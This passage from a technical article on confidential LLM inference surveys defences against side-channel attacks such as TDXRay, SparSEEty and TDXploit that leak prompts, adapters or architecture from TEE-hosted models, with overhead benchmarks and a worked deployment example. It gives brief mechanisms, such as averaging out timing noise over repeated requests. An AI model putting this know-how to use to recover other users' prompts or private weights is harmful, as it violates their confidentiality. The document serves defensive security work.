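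Dense inference, which reads every neuron's weights, stops the attack on skipped neurons, but *SparSEEty* notes that it can sacrifice up to a twofold speedup. An operator can limit the loss by using dense inference only for confidential requests, but the host will then know which requests are confidential.

An option with less overhead is to store the neurons' weights in a secret random order and encrypt the disk. The host can still see which pages the server reads, but can't link them to particular neurons. This protects against an attacker who can't send prompts, but one who can will be able to learn the access pattern for known text, because the order stays the same between requests. An ORAM could keep changing the order, but with much more overhead.

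### Separate hardware stops neighbours, not the host

Renting a whole machine removes co-located attackers, as long as the operator doesn't run other people's code on it. On a shared machine, the operator can partition the last-level processor cache. If each cache set has 12 lines, for example, the processor can reserve four for the model and leave eight for other programs. Other programs then can't displace the model's lines, which removes the signal Prime+Probe needs. A large model probably loses little speed, because its weights don't fit into the cache anyway.

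Cache partitioning doesn't necessarily stop Flush+Reload. It controls where the processor puts new cache lines, but a program may still get a fast read from a line in another partition. The operator therefore also has to give the model private copies of its libraries and data files, and turn off page deduplication.

The model also needs its own cores. Turning off simultaneous multithreading may slow inference less than other work. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports better performance when a TDX virtual machine used only one thread per core. Using one thread per core improves security only if the operator keeps other programs off the second thread.

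These measures do little against a malicious host. The host decides which programs share a core and how to partition the processor cache, and can change both at any time. SNPeek used a cache partition to make its cache attack more precise. A dedicated machine doesn't help either, since the provider's hypervisor still runs on it.

### Obscuring what the program does

Obelix is a compiler extension that protects a whole program without requiring the developer to find the leaks. It divides the code into blocks with the same number of instructions, and places memory reads and writes at the same points in each block. The program fetches every block of code or data through an ORAM and copies it to a working area before using it. Obelix also makes encrypted data look different after each write.

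This design is meant to protect against cache attacks, single-stepping and ciphertext side channels. Unlike constant-time code, it is also meant to hide which algorithm is running. The guarantee against single-stepping is based on measurements as well as design. After a million measurements on an Intel processor, the researchers couldn't distinguish a multiplication from a copy, but they could distinguish a division. They accept that far more measurements might reveal smaller differences.

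The Obelix paper describes its overhead as considerable, and for a large model it would be prohibitive. Obelix reads all the data for every memory access and handles at most 8 bytes at a time. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, so producing one token would take two billion accesses, each of which scans all 16 GB. At 100 GB per second, one token would take about ten years. Obelix is better suited to small programs, such as one that unlocks the key to the model file.

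Random noise is cheaper, but repeated requests can remove it. Suppose a server adds a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds to hide a difference of 0.1 milliseconds. The delays have a standard deviation of about 2.9 milliseconds, and averaging over n requests divides this by √n. To reduce the error to a fifth of the difference, or 0.02 milliseconds, the attacker needs

(2.9 / 0.02)² ≈ 21,000 requests

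At ten requests per second, this takes 35 minutes. Meanwhile, every user waits an extra 5 milliseconds on average. Noise added by the processor, as in TEEcorrelate, makes averaging much slower but doesn't prevent it.

### Detecting an attack from inside the virtual machine

Hornetz and colleagues suggest a monitor inside the virtual machine that checks for unusually many page faults and cache misses. TDX makes this possible by giving the virtual machine its own view of the performance counters. However, page faults that the host causes go to the host, so the monitor would probably have to detect them indirectly, from lost time and extra cache misses.

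The first stage of TDXRay should be easy to notice, because inference ran about ten times slower than normal for hours while the attacker located the vocabulary in memory. SparSEEty is much harder to detect, because it slows inference by only a few percent. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would often go off when nothing is wrong.

The host can also start monitoring before the operator has measured the normal speed, so the operator should take that measurement on a machine they trust. Detection can limit how long an attack lasts, but even a correct alarm may come too late to protect the first user, because TDXRay can recover a prompt from a single run of the tokenizer.

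### Changes to the processor

Two of TDXRay's signals exist because Intel's processor cache can't hold two copies of a line under different encryption keys. Hornetz and colleagues propose adding the key's identity to the tag that the processor uses to find a cached line. Both copies could then stay in the cache without interfering.

Key-tagged lines wouldn't stop page-fault tracking, so SparSEEty would still work. They also wouldn't stop Prime+Probe, in which programs compete for cache space rather than for the same line. Hornetz and colleagues therefore also suggest letting a virtual machine fix the state of its most sensitive pages, so that the host can't block them. This would make it harder to move the virtual machine to another server, but many model servers never need to move.

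Neither change is available to customers today. On AMD processors, Ciphertext Hiding and counter virtualization already remove two other signals if the provider has enabled these features.

### Matching defences to secrets and observers

| Secret | Remote client | Co-located attacker | Malicious host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Little to fix, since only coarse timing leaks | Dedicated machine, or partitioned processor cache and separate cores | No complete defence on a CPU; counter virtualization removes one signal |
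| Weights or private adapter | Accept only tokens, or scale numeric inputs | Branch-free activation functions, subnormal numbers turned off, dedicated machine | Confidential virtual machine, encrypted disk, branch-free activation functions; on AMD, also Ciphertext Hiding |
| Prompts | Separate prefix cache for each user | Private copies of model and library files, embedding lookup on the GPU | Confidential virtual machine, oblivious tokenizer, dense inference |
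| Answers | Fixed output rate and rounded lengths | As for prompts, plus separate cores | As for prompts, plus oblivious detokenizer |

An operator who doesn't trust the host needs the defences in the last column first, because a dedicated machine doesn't protect against it. The software changes in that column also protect against many attacks by neighbours.

### What confidential inference itself costs

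Running a model in a TEE slows it down even without any of these extra defences. The measured cost varies widely:

| Hardware | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 12.1% to 23.8% |
| Nvidia H100 | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 4% to 8% lower throughput |
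| Rented Nvidia H100 with TDX | Wang and colleagues | 15.0% to 17.5% lower throughput |
| Nvidia B200 with TDX, well configured | Asad and Grunseid | 1% to 3% lower throughput |
| Nvidia B200 with TDX, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 30% to 40% |

The CPU figures are for Llama 2 models. The overhead is higher with two processors, partly because the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them.

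Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. At a fixed request rate, confidential mode increased the time to the first token by 21.8% for Mistral 7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the throughput in confidential mode, which is lower. Relative to normal operation, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

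The larger model also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, which a test under light load would not have shown. Its throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. With 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode.

On the B200, much of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from sending commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their simulated decode step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but the ratio fell to 1.04 when they recorded the whole step in advance as one command. This faster configuration may also be safer, because it hides the number of layers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but they say that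 Nvidia reports similarly low overhead.

### A private model on rented hardware

Suppose a company has fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a private LoRA adapter to answer questions about employment law. It rents a TDX virtual machine with one H100. The base model is public, so the secrets are the adapter and the clients' questions and answers. The observers are the cloud provider and the other clients.

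The company protects the adapter first. It encrypts the disk and releases the key only after checking the attestation reports of both the virtual machine and the GPU. It also adds the adapter's values to the base weights in advance, so that every matrix has the same size as in the public model and its size reveals nothing about the adapter.

The 16 GB of weights fit into the H100's 80 GB, so the company runs the whole model on the GPU. The company confirms that the server also looks up embeddings there and doesn't move any layers to the CPU, which rules out SparSEEty in its published form.

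The tokenizer is now the weakest point. Llama's vocabulary is public, and the provider can pose as a client and send known prompts. TDXRay needs nothing more to locate the vocabulary, so the company installs an oblivious tokenizer and detokenizer. This lengthens the wait for the first token, which the company's clients will notice more than users with long documents would, because their questions are mostly short.

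To protect clients from one another, the company gives each of them a separate prefix cache.

The provider can still see roughly how long each question and answer is. The company can round lengths up, for instance by sending 1,000 bytes for a 620-byte question, but processing time may still partly reveal the true length. The company should tell its clients about this leak.

Finally, the company has to plan for lower throughput. If it expects to need ten H100s in normal mode, it would need 12 or 13 in confidential mode, based on the throughput figures from Wang and colleagues. Those figures don't include the oblivious tokenizer, so the company should measure the complete system under its own load.

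If the provider offered only AMD machines, the company would also ask for Zen 5 processors with Ciphertext Hiding and counter virtualization turned on.

### Testing the defences, and testing them again

The company should test the compiled program, because a compiler can reintroduce branches. The defence of an activation function passes only if every input produces the same sequence of instructions and memory addresses.

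Testing an ORAM requires a classifier, because the addresses it accesses change even when the prompt stays the same. The two prompts that the classifier tries to distinguish should have the same length and need the same number of lookups. With 1,000 test traces, half from each prompt, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between 47% and 53%. A higher score suggests a leak, and the tester should repeat the measurement with new traces.

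The tester should also run the same test on the unprotected program. If the classifier can't find the known leak there, finding no leak in the protected program is not evidence of safety.

The operator has to repeat these tests after every change to the compiler, the libraries, the model's vocabulary or the server's optimisations. The operator also has to repeat them when moving to another type of processor, because libraries such as PyTorch run different code on different hardware.

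Operators need to add newly published attacks to the tests they run on firmware updates. Intel changed its defence against single-stepping in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all single-stepping attacks then known. *TDXploit* then presented a new attack that works out the defence's internal state and predicts what it will do. The attack single-stepped with an accuracy above 99.99%, higher than without the defence. The updated module would still have passed a test that used only the older attacks.
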